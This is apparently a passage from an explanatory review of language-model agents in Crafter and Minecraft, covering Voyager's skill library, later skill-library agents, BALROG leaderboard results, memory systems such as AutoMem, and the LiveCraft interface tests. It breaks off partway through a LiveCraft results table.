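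*AgentKit* describes an agent that keeps notes on what the rules leave out. It also failed at first to build a table with one piece of wood, but it compared the result with what it had expected, collected more wood, and recorded the correct amount by step 11. However, it wrongly recorded that a stone pickaxe requires three stones instead of one. Using a mixture of GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5, it earned a reward of 12.8 ± 2.1 and a score of 20.6% over three games. It matched the original SPRING's reward while relying less on luck, but its score was lower because it unlocked fewer of the rare achievements.

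## How does Voyager learn skills in Minecraft, and what did it show?

SPRING's prompt contained the same rules throughout a game, and nothing carried over to the next. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is a Minecraft agent that accumulates what it learns. It uses GPT-4 to write a short program for each task, tries the program in the game, and saves those that work in a skill library so that later programs can call them. GPT-4's parameters never change, so everything Voyager learns is in the library and in its lists of completed and failed tasks.

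Nobody gives Voyager a target such as a diamond. Its standing instruction is to discover as many different things as it can.

### The learning loop

Voyager repeats these steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the player's situation and the lists of completed and failed tasks, then proposes the next task in a short phrase, such as "Mine 3 iron ore".
2. The software finds the five stored programs whose descriptions best match the task.
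3. GPT-4 writes a program in JavaScript, which can call those five programs and a set of ready-made functions.
4. The game runs the program. The software collects any error messages, along with the messages that the functions post in the game's chat.
5. GPT-4, with a separate prompt that makes it act as a critic, compares the player's new state with the task. It reports success or failure, and after a failure it suggests what to change.
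6. After a failure, GPT-4 uses the messages and the criticism to write a new version. After a success, the software adds the program to the library.

GPT-4 can write up to four versions of a program for a task. If all of them fail, Voyager adds the task to its list of failed tasks, and GPT-4 may propose it again later.

The proposal step determines the order in which Voyager advances through the tech tree. While GITM and Plan4MC start from a goal and work backwards through the recipes, Voyager starts from the player's current situation and looks for a new task that is not too hard. That might be collecting a log if the player has nothing, or collecting sand or cactus before iron if the player is in a desert. To help choose, GPT-3.5 writes and answers questions about the situation, optionally using pages from a Minecraft wiki.

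Voyager receives no images of the game, so the critic has to judge success mainly from the player's inventory. The prompt therefore rules out tasks that involve building, placing, planting or trading. It also rules out making a shelter, even at night, so that the player keeps exploring.

Survival matters little in this setup. A player that dies reappears nearby with everything it was carrying. GPT-4 also doesn't receive the player's health and hunger when it proposes tasks until Voyager has completed 15 tasks, although it does receive them when it writes and checks programs. Voyager still has to work through long chains of prerequisites and choose among parallel goals, but it faces little of the pressure that hunger and zombies create in Crafter.

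### A stone shovel, from proposal to reuse

In an example that Wang and colleagues published, GPT-4 tried to make a stone shovel, and the game's feedback showed that the player needed two more planks to make sticks and two more sticks to make the shovel. GPT-4 then revised its code to count the player's sticks and, if there are fewer than two, the planks. If there are too few planks, the code mines an acacia log and turns it into planks. It then makes the sticks and the shovel. The critic can confirm the result by finding a stone shovel in the inventory.

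Before Voyager stores a program, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of what the program does. Another model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a new task, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for solving it, and Voyager looks for the programs whose descriptions have embeddings closest to the suggestion's. In 309 test lookups, the right program ranked first 80% of the time and in the top five 96.5% of the time.

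A stored program can spare GPT-4 many later decisions. The published program for smelting five pieces of raw iron calls craftFurnace if the player has no furnace, so GPT-4 does not have to work out how to get one again. The program for catching fish calls craftFishingRod in the same way.

One successful run does not show that a program works in every situation. For example, a published program for making planks mines a log if the player has none, but does not check the inventory again afterwards. The variable for the type of plank stays empty, so the program works only if the player already has logs. Many of the programs are also narrow, although the prompt asks for general ones. One mines exactly ten blocks of a particular stone below a certain depth and assumes that the player has an iron pickaxe.

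### Results

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager and three other agents three times each, for up to 160 rounds per run. In each round, Voyager writes and runs one version of a program. It collected 63 different items per run on average, 3.3 times as many as the next best agent, AutoGPT, which uses a language model to split a goal into subgoals. The other two agents were ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion, which also reflects on its mistakes. Neither collected more than five different items in any run.

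Voyager consistently found more items than AutoGPT. The published item lists show 58, 63 and 67 items for Voyager's three runs and 11, 22 and 25 for AutoGPT's. Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents.

The next table shows the average number of rounds each agent needed to make its first tool of each material.

| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
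| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |

According to these figures, Voyager made its first wooden tool about 15 times as fast as AutoGPT and its first iron tool about 6 times as fast. AutoGPT's averages are doubtful because they imply that it made iron tools in all three runs, but its item list for one run contains no tools. Voyager's single diamond tool was a sword, according to its item lists.

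Wang and colleagues then tested whether the library would help in a new world. The player started with nothing and had to make four items that Voyager had not been set as tasks before. It had three attempts at each item, with up to 50 rounds per attempt. GPT-4 broke each task into subgoals. The numbers in brackets are the average rounds taken in successful attempts.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
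|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 3 of 3 (19) | 3 of 3 (18) | 3 of 3 (21) | 3 of 3 (18) |
| Voyager without its library | 2 of 3 (36) | 3 of 3 (30) | 3 of 3 (27) | 3 of 3 (26) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 1 of 3 (39) | 1 of 3 (30) | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (30) |
| AutoGPT | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with its library and in 11 without it. The library mainly made Voyager faster, cutting the number of rounds by between a fifth and a half. AutoGPT succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts with Voyager's library and in none without it. The library's programs therefore helped another agent too, but less than Voyager's way of checking and revising its work did.

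### Which parts of Voyager mattered?

Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced one part of Voyager at a time and counted the items it found.

Choosing tasks in a sensible order mattered most. When the software picked tasks at random from 101 items that Voyager had collected before, the number of items it obtained fell by 93%, to about four. Most items in Minecraft require other items first, so a random task is often impossible for a player who has just started.

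Voyager also did worse when it followed a fixed list of ten tasks, written by people and ending with a diamond, than when GPT-4 chose its tasks. One task on the list was to collect 11 cobblestones, exactly enough for a stone pickaxe and a furnace. This comparison favors GPT-4's choices because the list was meant to lead straight to a diamond, not to produce many different items.

Removing the critic cut the number of items Voyager found by 73%, to about 17, because it had no way to check whether a task was finished or needed another try. Changing the model that wrote the programs had an even larger effect. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 as with GPT-3.5.

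Without the skill library, Voyager's progress levelled off in the later rounds. This fits the results for tools, where the library made no clear difference for wood and stone but probably helped with iron. The library was more useful once Voyager had long chains of steps to reuse.

Voyager did about equally well with a later version of GPT-4, whereas SPRING's results fell sharply when *AgentKit* ran it with GPT-4-turbo.

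### Limits of the comparison

Voyager found so many more items than AutoGPT that three runs are enough to show the difference. Three runs are too few to estimate reliably how often Voyager can make a diamond tool, since one success in three is compatible with a true rate of 10% or 80%.

The other agents were also weak opponents. Wang and colleagues had to adapt them from text tasks to Minecraft, and gave them only the broad goal of exploring and getting as many items as possible. AutoGPT treated a subgoal as complete if the program ran without an error, even if the player had not obtained anything. The comparison therefore shows that the complete Voyager design beat simpler agents, but the tests that remove one part at a time give better evidence of why.

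Voyager's code interface automates much of the play. One call to mineBlock finds blocks of a given type within 32 blocks of the player, walks to them, mines them and picks them up. The published code does not check whether the player could see the blocks, whereas Zhu and colleagues say they kept GITM from seeing through solid rock. Wang and colleagues deliberately set perception and movement aside, so they did not compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen, such as VPT. Functions like mineBlock can matter a great deal, as in *LiveCraft*.

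GPT-4 also started with a lot of knowledge about Minecraft. *Lomekwi* (2026), which examines how agents discover tools, uses Voyager as an example. To discover how to get rotten flesh, a player has to see a zombie, recognize that zombies drop it, and kill one. GPT-4 already had the information about what zombies drop, so it could skip the second step, which a new human player would have to learn. Voyager learned which programs work, but it didn't have to discover most of the game's rules.

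GPT-4's knowledge of Minecraft was not always right. It sometimes proposed making a copper sword or chestplate, neither of which existed in the game. Its programs tried to use cobblestone as fuel or called functions that Voyager did not have. The critic also made mistakes, such as not recognizing that spider string in the inventory meant the player had killed a spider.

An agent can avoid impossible tasks by exploring first and naming the task afterwards. In *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback*, GPT-4o plays Crafter without a specific goal, then writes instructions that match what it did. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, trains on these examples, and GPT-4o explores again to address the smaller model's weaknesses. The training stores skills in the model's parameters instead of in programs. After three rounds, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 30.4% progress,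 up from 11.6%. It reached 24.5% when GPT-4o proposed tasks without exploring first, but the results varied too much to be sure that exploring first helped.

### Odyssey: a library written by people

People can also write an agent's skill library in advance. For *ODYSSEY*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 basic skills and 183 more complex ones for Minecraft. Each complex skill checks its own prerequisites. If the player has no iron pickaxe, the skill for mining a diamond calls the skill for making one, which in turn calls any other skills it needs.

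In 120 attempts, the programs in this library got a diamond within ten minutes 92.5% of the time and within 15 minutes every time. Human players take a median of about 20 minutes. The programs already contain the whole chain of steps, so the language model has nothing left to plan. The result shows that people can write a reliable route to a diamond as code, so getting a diamond is a poor test of planning for an agent with such a library.

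Liu and colleagues also used the library with LLaMA-3-8B, a small openly available model that they trained further on questions and answers from a Minecraft wiki. They compared this agent with Voyager on 13 tasks, most of which involved preparing for and winning a fight. They ran Voyager with GPT-4o-mini because they estimated that GPT-4 would cost thousands of dollars per experiment.

Over all 13 tasks, Odyssey succeeded in 72 of 104 attempts (69%) and Voyager in 24 of 39 (62%), a small difference for so few attempts. Odyssey usually needed far fewer calls to the model, though. It defeated a zombie after 10 calls on average, compared with 67 for Voyager. Without the library, the 8B model could hardly write any working programs. The experiment does not show how Odyssey compares with Voyager using GPT-4.

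### What happens as a library grows?

Voyager adds programs to its library but has no way to repair one that later proves faulty. Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026), in *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, tested whether this limits Voyager's performance. They first ran its published code six times with GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. Voyager made iron tools in every run and diamond tools in two of the six, the same rate as in the original paper. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, an openly available model, it made diamond tools in one run of six.

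Their own agent, PSN, made diamond tools in all six runs with each model, and needed 35 rounds on average with GPT-5-mini. It handles stored programs differently:

- It plans backwards from the goal and looks for stored programs that meet each requirement before writing new ones.
- When a task fails, it traces which of the programs involved caused the failure and repairs them.
- It changes reliable programs less often than unreliable ones.
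- It merges programs that do similar things, and undoes the merge if its success rate on recent tasks drops by more than 20%.

Without the repairs, PSN never made a diamond tool in three runs, although it made iron tools about as quickly as it did with them.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the agents could still do old tasks after learning new ones. PSN mostly could, but Voyager's success rate on old tasks fell quickly. Voyager doesn't delete its old programs, so it presumably retrieves the wrong ones or writes new programs that use them badly.

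After Voyager had built its library of 58 programs, Claude Opus 4.5 reorganized them to remove repetition, but the resulting agent completed only 69% of a series of tasks that combined several skills. PSN, which reorganizes its programs while playing, completed 85%.

### SpeedRunner and the Crafter test

In *Better, Faster, Stronger* (August 2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues gave Voyager a harder test. They adapted it to Crafter and compared it with their own agent, SpeedRunner, using GPT-5.4-mini for both. They let each agent learn from 200 games, then tested it in 30 new worlds. They repeated the whole experiment three times.

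SpeedRunner alternates between playing and revising its skills, which are programs. After every ten games, a coding agent writes analysis programs to search the game records for repeated failures, then adds, edits or deletes skills. In one case, a skill for walking to a resource kept failing because nothing suitable was in view, so the agent added a skill that searches the area first.

SpeedRunner did best, but every method stayed below 30% progress, or fewer than seven of the 22 achievements per game. In the comparison of individual libraries, Voyager reached 14.7%, while ASI, another agent that stores programs, reached 20.5%. In one of Voyager's three runs, the agent made 15.3% progress with its full library and 17.3% with no library. The difference is less than half an achievement per game, so the library may not have hurt progress, but it did not help much.

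Voyager's libraries in this test were repetitive and averaged 1,077 programs, compared with 22 for SpeedRunner. One library had 212 nearly identical programs for collecting a single log. Voyager's programs also rarely called one another. Huang and colleagues measured density, the share of all possible calls between programs that occur, as 0.0005 for Voyager and 0.149 for SpeedRunner. Density exaggerates the contrast because the number of possible calls grows much faster than the number of programs. These densities work out to roughly one call for every two programs in Voyager's libraries and three calls per program in SpeedRunner's.

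These results do not mean that the original Voyager failed to work, because the new test differs from Minecraft in several ways:

| | Voyager in Minecraft (2023) | Voyager in Crafter (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-5.4-mini |
| World | the same one throughout a run | a new one for every game |
| After death | the player keeps its inventory and continues | the game ends and nothing carries over except the library |
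| After a failed program | up to four versions, continuing in the same world | no second try from the same position once the game ends |
| Goal | as many different things as possible | the 22 achievements |
| Basic functions | finding, reaching and mining a block in one call | one game action per call |
| Programs the model can see while playing | the five closest matches | the whole library |

Huang and colleagues banned retries to imitate situations in which an agent cannot undo its actions. But Voyager depends on trying a program, reading the error and trying again, so the test removes one of its main strengths.

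Showing the model the whole library may also have hurt Voyager. Huang and colleagues tested this by showing the model only the 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800 newest programs from one library. They found that none of these versions clearly beat playing without a library, and concluded that the library's contents were a bigger problem than its size. But the newest programs are not necessarily the most relevant, so it is unclear whether Voyager would have done better with its original method of retrieving five programs by description.

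The basic functions probably matter too. Shi and colleagues also ran Voyager in Crafter, giving it ready-made functions modelled on those for Minecraft. Voyager did worse than PSN but earned steadier rewards than agents that planned without a skill library.

Even in a well-organized library, a program that collects wood in a fixed way may be unsuitable for a game like Crafter, where a zombie can appear halfway through. To handle such cases, SpeedRunner edited its existing programs to include fighting, while Voyager kept writing new ones for particular encounters.

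SpeedRunner's clearest advantage was efficiency. By the end of training in Crafter, its model generated less than a third as much text per game as ASI's. But when Huang and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, a method that only updates written advice in the prompt did better than SpeedRunner in all three environments they tested. In Crafter, SpeedRunner had cut calls to the model by 94%, and they suspect it relied too much on fixed programs to make decisions.

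### Skill libraries outside games

Agents now use skill libraries outside Minecraft too, often as written instructions. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 87 tasks in eight fields. Skills that people had selected raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and small, focused sets worked better than exhaustive ones.

Skills that models write for themselves do not always help. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites a SkillsBench result in which such skills lowered success by 1.3 percentage points on average and improved it in only one of five combinations. The survey suggests that Voyager did better because the game lets it check each program. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes ASPIRE, a robotics system with a stricter check. Several coding agents share one library, and the system accepts a repaired program only after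 a separate agent has repeated the success.

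## How well do language models play Crafter now?

SPRING and Voyager add software to a language model to handle planning, checking or memory. *BALROG*, a benchmark from late 2024, tests every model in the same simple setup with much less help, so its results show more directly how the models themselves have improved. The best result on its Crafter test rose from about seven achievements per game in 2024 to between twelve and thirteen in 2025. Hafner's human experts averaged 13.9.

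### The BALROG test

BALROG includes six games: Crafter, BabyAI (following instructions in a small grid of rooms), TextWorld (a text adventure), Baba Is AI (a puzzle in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around), and the dungeon games MiniHack and NetHack. For Crafter, it uses the text wrapper from *SmartPlay*.

The opening prompt names and briefly describes the 17 actions and lists the 22 achievements. At each step, the model sees up to 16 recent observations and replies with its next action. If the reply isn't a valid action, the software returns an error message and the player does nothing for that step. The prompt lists wood, coal and iron as the materials for an iron pickaxe but leaves out that the player needs a stone pickaxe to mine the iron, so the model must have learned this in training or discover it during play. The basic setup also gives the model no place to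 keep notes on what it saw more than 16 observations ago.

Each model plays ten games on different maps, and its score is its average progress. Each average has a standard error, which estimates how much the average would typically vary if the model played another ten games. One achievement is worth about 4.5 percentage points, so a standard error of 4.4 points is about one achievement per game.

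In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o led with 33.1%, and four other models were within three points. These models could collect wood, craft items, drink and fight, but they did not learn to build shelters against monsters at night. *AUTOMEM* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from SPRING's) lists results for later models from BALROG's public leaderboard.

| Model | Released | Progress | Achievements per game |
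|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 33.1 ± 2.3% | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 36.4 ± 3.8% | 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 55.0 ± 6.0% | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 49.5 ± 3.1% | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 57.3 ± 4.4% | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Thinking | 2026 | 55.0 ± 6.4% | 12.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro scores 24 points higher than GPT-4o, about five times the standard error of the difference, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The order of the last four models is much less certain. Gemini 3 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 7.8 points, with a standard error of about 5.4. Nearly all of the improvement had come by the time of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none of the three later models is clearly better than it.

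Smaller models are still far behind. When Huang and colleagues tested SpeedRunner and competing methods with GPT-5.4-mini, none reached 30%, even though the model received the full game history and a more detailed description of its surroundings.

### Pictures, lists and maps

How the game is shown to a model also affects its results. *BALROG* tested some models with a picture of the current screen added to the text. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 30% to 37%, but Llama 3.2 90B did so much worse that it fell behind the 11B version. One possible reason was that Crafter's flat, tiled pictures look unlike the images in the models' training data. *BALROG* therefore redrew the game in three dimensions with Minecraft's graphics, but the models did no better.

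*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) draws the surroundings as a map of text characters, with one symbol per cell and a legend explaining the symbols. The model can then see directly that a tree is next to the player, instead of working it out from a list of distances. All five models tested on BALROG's version of Crafter made more progress on average with the map than with the original text descriptions.

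One of the five was GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model in the table above. It completed 65% of the MiniHack tasks with BALROG's original descriptions and 85% with the map, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Pro on the leaderboard. The newest models can therefore probably do better at Crafter than the best result on the leaderboard.

The main tests in *GlyphBench* use the full version of Craftax, an extended relative of Crafter with nine floors to explore. They measure reward as a share of the 226-point maximum. Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same game in three formats, for five episodes each. It earned 11.4% of the maximum with the character map, 3.7% with pictures, and 0.3% with Craftax's own text description, which lists all 99 visible cells by coordinates.

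The text list gives slightly more information about the terrain than the map, which uses one symbol for both grass and path and hides the ground under a monster. But the map's status display gives the player's absolute position, which the list omits, so layout may not explain the whole difference.

They also compared two ways of handling the model's memory. In the basic version, the model sees the conversation so far. The other version keeps notes on plans, lessons, landmarks and explored areas, which the model updates every five steps and after important events. This version also gives the model advice for the current floor, such as when to stop collecting stone and go downstairs. With the basic version, Sol's results levelled off at about 11% however much reasoning it did. With the notes and advice, they kept rising, to 15.8% at the highest reasoning setting. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna,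 did better with the basic version.

GPT-6 Astra played one game with the map, the notes and the advice, and earned 51.4% of the maximum in 2,304 steps. One game is too few for a reliable average, but Sol averaged less than a third of that score under the same conditions.

### SPRING compared with newer models

In 2023, SPRING used GPT-4 and earned an average reward of 12.3. That corresponds to 12.3 to 13.2 achievements per game, or 56% to 60% progress, which is about the same as Gemini 3 Pro, although the GPT-4 model was more than two years older.

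The two results are not strictly comparable, for several reasons:

- SPRING gave GPT-4 the requirements of every tool, taken from Hafner's paper. BALROG's prompt gives only some of them.
- GPT-4 had to answer nine set questions before every action. BALROG asks only for the action, although recent models can reason before they reply.
- GPT-4 saw descriptions of just two screens, while BALROG's models see up to 16.
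- SPRING played only five games, and its result did not hold up with GPT-4-turbo. BALROG's models play ten.
- BALROG's games end after 2,000 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original game. This probably made little difference, because SPRING's longest game lasted about 500.

Even so, the similarity suggests that written rules and a fixed order of questions helped GPT-4 about as much as two years of progress helped models with a plain prompt. GPT-4o, a newer model than the GPT-4 used in SPRING, reached only 7.3 achievements in BALROG. SPRING's tests also support this, since the rules helped GPT-4 little without the questions.

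The comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the questions, and newer models may have learned Crafter's rules during training. Running the same model with and without extra support, as the AutoMem experiments do, would be more informative.

### AutoMem: improving an agent's notes

AutoMem lets a model keep notes in ordinary files. At each step, the model decides whether to record anything about what just happened, then searches or reads its files as needed and chooses the next game action. The files are reset for every game.

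Wu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model from 2024, and improved the agent in two stages. In both stages, a stronger model reviewed complete game records, which can be too long for people to check by hand.

**Revising the software.** Claude Opus 4.6 read the records, the resulting notes and the agent's code to find where things went wrong, then rewrote the prompts, the code and the layout of the files. The new version played the same ten maps as the old one, and the software kept it only if average progress rose. This process produced five successive versions for Crafter.

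Qwen2.5-32B then played 100 more games on other maps with the final version. Claude Opus 4.7 selected 1,597 examples of good decisions about notes from these games, all written by Qwen, and chose the settings for training a copy of Qwen on them. The trained copy handled the notes, while the original model chose the actions in the game.

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Progress in Crafter | Achievements per game |
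|---|---|---|
| Last 16 steps, no files | 19.6 ± 3.5% | 4.3 |
| With files, before any revision | 25.0 ± 5.5% | 5.5 |
| After the software revisions | 47.3 ± 2.1% | 10.4 |
| After training as well | 51.4 ± 3.8% | 11.3 |

Files alone made little difference, since the first gain is smaller than its standard error. The software revisions nearly doubled progress. Their contents show which failures they addressed:

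| Revision | What it added | Failure it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A file with the tech tree and survival rules, a list of goals, and warnings about low health, food or water | Not knowing what a tool requires, and neglecting basic needs |
| 2 | A report of what the last step added to the inventory, a checklist of the 22 achievements, and a way to detect pacing back and forth | Not noticing failed actions, forgetting what is left to do, and walking in circles |
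| 3 | A list of what the player can make now, shown near a table | Missing opportunities to craft |
| 4 | An estimate of the next crafting step and the material it needs, and warnings about nearby monsters | Wandering without a useful subgoal |
| 5 | A check that blocks crafting without the materials, sleeping next to a monster, and repeated waiting | Repeating impossible or dangerous actions |

AutoMem's second and fifth revisions would also have helped SPRING when GPT-4 wrongly believed that it had built a table from one piece of wood. The second would have reported that the inventory had not changed, and the fifth would have stopped the attempt.

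Better records also reduced wasted effort. Wu and colleagues counted the steps in which the player's action had no effect or the player kept reversing direction. The share of these steps fell by 32% to 65% across Crafter, MiniHack and NetHack. The agent also wrote 68% to 83% fewer redundant notes, and fewer of its searches returned nothing. In Crafter, the model received about a quarter less text at each step.

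The 22-point gain comes from better notes, supplied rules and automatic checks, so Wu and colleagues overstate their case when they attribute it to improved memory alone. The goal list, the checklist and the tidier files are aids to memory. The tech tree in the first revision supplies rules, the same kind of help that SPRING got from Hafner's paper. The fourth revision does part of the planning, and the fifth prevents mistakes whatever the model remembers.

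The gains Wu and colleagues report are probably slightly too large. They used the same ten maps to decide whether to keep a revision and to report results, so a version could be kept because it got lucky on those maps. Such luck is unlikely to explain a rise from 25% to 47%, but it could explain much of the four points from training, which amount to less than one achievement per game.

Training changed how the model used its files. In Crafter, it wrote 0.84 notes per search before training and 0.39 after, so it was more likely to check what it already knew before adding something. In one example, the agent earned two achievements before the revisions, gathering wood and little else. After the revisions it earned 12, including stone tools, a furnace and iron. After training it earned 13 because it also found food, but it got no further along the tech tree.

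The final agent, built on Qwen2.5-32B, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on the leaderboard. But Opus played without the agent's rules, notes and checks, and might also improve with them, so this result doesn't show that Qwen2.5-32B became as capable as Opus. It is more reliable to compare the versions of the Qwen agent, where the same underlying model went from four achievements per game to eleven.

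### Learning from one game to the next

AutoMem's notes do not carry over between games. Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Should EARN Their Credit*, tested whether a model can improve over 10, 20 or 30 games without any change to its parameters. Their method, EARN, works as follows:

1. The model, Gemma-4-31B, proposes several actions and says how confident it is in each. The software turns these figures into probabilities.
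2. After each game, the software gives credit to the actions that led to a higher score. They get less credit if the agent has already reached that score repeatedly, so that it doesn't settle for the same easy achievements.
3. In later games, the software uses the credits to adjust the probabilities of the proposed actions.
4. In the last four games, the agent replays the stored actions from a good earlier game for as long as the situation matches the recorded one. It then goes back to choosing actions with the model.

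The adjusted probability of action a is proportional to p(a) · exp(βA(a)), where p(a) is the model's own probability, A(a) is the action's credit relative to the other proposed actions, and β sets how strongly past experience counts. For example, if the model gives two actions a probability of 50% each, their relative credits are +1 and −1, and β is 1, the probability of the action with the higher credit rises to about 88%.

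EARN earned 7.8 achievements per game after 10 games, 9.0 after 20 and 8.5 after 30. The best results among five other methods were 7.0, 8.3 and 6.0. These figures are averages over only the last four games, so EARN's leads after 10 and 20 games could easily be luck. More experience did not always help. An agent that received full records of earlier games in its prompt dropped from 8.3 achievements after 20 games to 4.0 after 30.

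Each of these games lasted at most 100 steps, which is too short for a sapling to ripen and often too short to reach iron. EARN's results therefore show that an agent can learn to collect the early achievements faster, but not whether it can manage a long game.

### Combining language models with trained agents

All of these agents ask a language model what to do at nearly every step. In a hybrid, the model instead chooses subgoals, and a small network trained by reinforcement learning carries them out. An early example is ELLM (2023). Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe it as using a language model to propose meaningful goals that guide another agent's exploration.

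The hybrid approach can help because Crafter's reward gives a learning agent little guidance between achievements. Carrying iron back to the table earns nothing, even though the player has to do it to make an iron pickaxe. A language model can give the network that step as a subgoal. The subgoals also have to be possible, so Fan and colleagues base their planning on a graph of Crafter's goals and prerequisites.

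A good controller does not make up for a poor plan, though. Park and colleagues' trained controller made an iron pickaxe half as often with a language model's plans as with hand-written planning rules. *EnvGen* instead used a language model only before play began, to design practice worlds for a small network.

Agents that rely only on training need far more experience in the game than SPRING does. DreamerV3's million training steps equal more than 3,000 games of SPRING's typical length. But the training helps in long games. Most of the games that Park and colleagues recorded lasted to the step limit, and their agent could find diamonds, which SPRING never did.

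The next table lists the three measures separately. The progress ranges are converted from the reward, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Player | Training in Crafter | Score | Reward | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | several hours of practice | 50.5% | 14.3 | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro in BALROG | none | – | – | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in BALROG | none | – | – | 49.5% |
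| Qwen2.5-32B with AutoMem | 100 games, plus repeated tests on ten maps | – | – | 51.4% |
| SPRING with GPT-4 | none | 27.3% | 12.3 | 56–60% |
| EnvGen's small network | Crafter and practice versions of it | 32.2% | – | – |
| DreamerV3 | 1 million steps | 14.5% | 11.7 | 53–57% |
| DreamerV2 | 1 million steps | 10.0% | 9.0 | 41–45% |
| Random actions | none | 1.6% | 2.1 | 10–14% |

Gemini 3 Pro, SPRING and DreamerV3 all unlock about 12 or 13 of the 22 achievements per game, but they may not unlock the same ones. Gemini 3 Pro's progress is 57.3%, and its score would be only about 13% if it unlocked almost the same achievements in every game. If it unlocked all 22 equally often, its score would be 57%, higher than the human experts'. We can't tell from the average how often it reached iron tools or a diamond.

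## How much of an agent's success in Minecraft depends on its interface?

Making a pickaxe takes one action in Crafter, but in Minecraft even collecting a piece of wood takes many mouse movements and key presses. Researchers differ in how much of this work they leave to the agent. *LiveCraft* tests the effect of this choice by running the same four systems through three interfaces. Their scores depended far more on the interface than on the model.

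### Between a plan and a key press

Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, recorded an agent using screenshots and simple movement commands to collect its first log. It turned towards a spruce tree and held down the attack button while walking forward for 25 ticks (a tick is a twentieth of a second), breaking two blocks of leaves. It attacked for another 200 ticks and broke four more blocks of leaves, but no wood. It then worked out that the trunk was to the left of the crosshair, turned, and got a log at tick 297, about 15 seconds after it started.

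The plan was correct from the start. The agent spent the 15 seconds finding the trunk in the picture, aiming at it and noticing that its attacks were hitting leaves. A function like Voyager's mineBlock handles all of this in one call.

Some earlier researchers trained a single network to play from the screen. VPT (2022), which GITM outperformed, learned to use the keyboard and mouse from online videos of people playing, and got as far as crafting diamond tools. DreamerV3 found diamonds by trial and error alone, but Scientific American reports that it needed about nine days of continuous play to find one, while expert players take 20 to 30 minutes. Its developers rewarded it for steps on the way to a diamond. They restarted the game every 30 minutes so that it would learn general rules instead of one particular world.

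In *JARVIS-1* (2023), a language model that can read images wrote the plan, and a learned controller turned each step into keyboard and mouse actions. The agent also stored plans that had worked and retrieved them in similar situations. It made a diamond pickaxe up to five times as often as VPT. Both agents played with keyboard and mouse, so this is better evidence for the value of planning and memory than GITM's lead over VPT, which owed much to GITM's easier interface.

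### What LiveCraft tests

In *LiveCraft*, the agent receives a goal in words. Separate software, which the agent cannot see, reads the state of the game and records which checkpoints the player has passed. The default set has 29 tasks:

- Eight survival stages cover the route to the Ender Dragon. Each starts with the equipment that part of the game requires and lasts up to two hours. The stage on Nether resources, for example, starts with a lit portal and asks for blaze rods and ender pearls.
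- One long run starts with nothing and gives the agent ten hours to defeat the dragon.
- Twenty maps come from Minecraft players, two from each of ten categories such as mazes, parkour, combat and puzzles. Each lasts two or three hours.

A survival score is the percentage of checkpoints passed. The stages have 89 checkpoints in total, and the long run has 76. Each community map is scored out of 100 using its own measures of progress. On a combat map called Apocalyptic, for example, the player earns five points for each wave of enemies until it first dies. In the survival tasks, the player loses no points for dying but has to find its way back from the starting point.

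Three of the systems ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software for programming: Claude Opus 5.5 and the Chinese models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Each system used these three interfaces:

| | Screen | Basic tools | Macro tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | screenshots | text about what the player could see, with coordinates | text about the whole loaded area, including buried ore |
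| Walking | holding keys and turning the camera | going to a point up to 64 blocks away, without digging or bridging | long routes, with digging and bridging |
| Mining | aiming and holding the mouse button | mining one visible block within 4.5 blocks | finding, mining and picking up a requested number of blocks |
| Crafting | clicking on inventory slots | making one recipe | making an item and the parts it requires |
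| Between calls | the player stands still | the player stands still | software eats, dodges and fights for the player |

The basic tools also include a map of what the player has seen and a place to save notes. The macro tools, which come from a community project, have routines for fighting the dragon.

Each system had only one run per task in each of six settings, which combined three interfaces with two kinds of timing. The game either ran in real time while the model generated its response or paused between calls. When the systems played from the screen in real time, an average of 14 to 44 seconds of play passed between actions, depending on the system.

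### Three interfaces, four models

The table shows the average score over the eight survival stages.

| Interface and clock | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, real time | 27.7 | 12.8 | 30.3 | 11.5 |
| Screen, paused | 21.0 | 21.4 | 38.4 | 15.8 |
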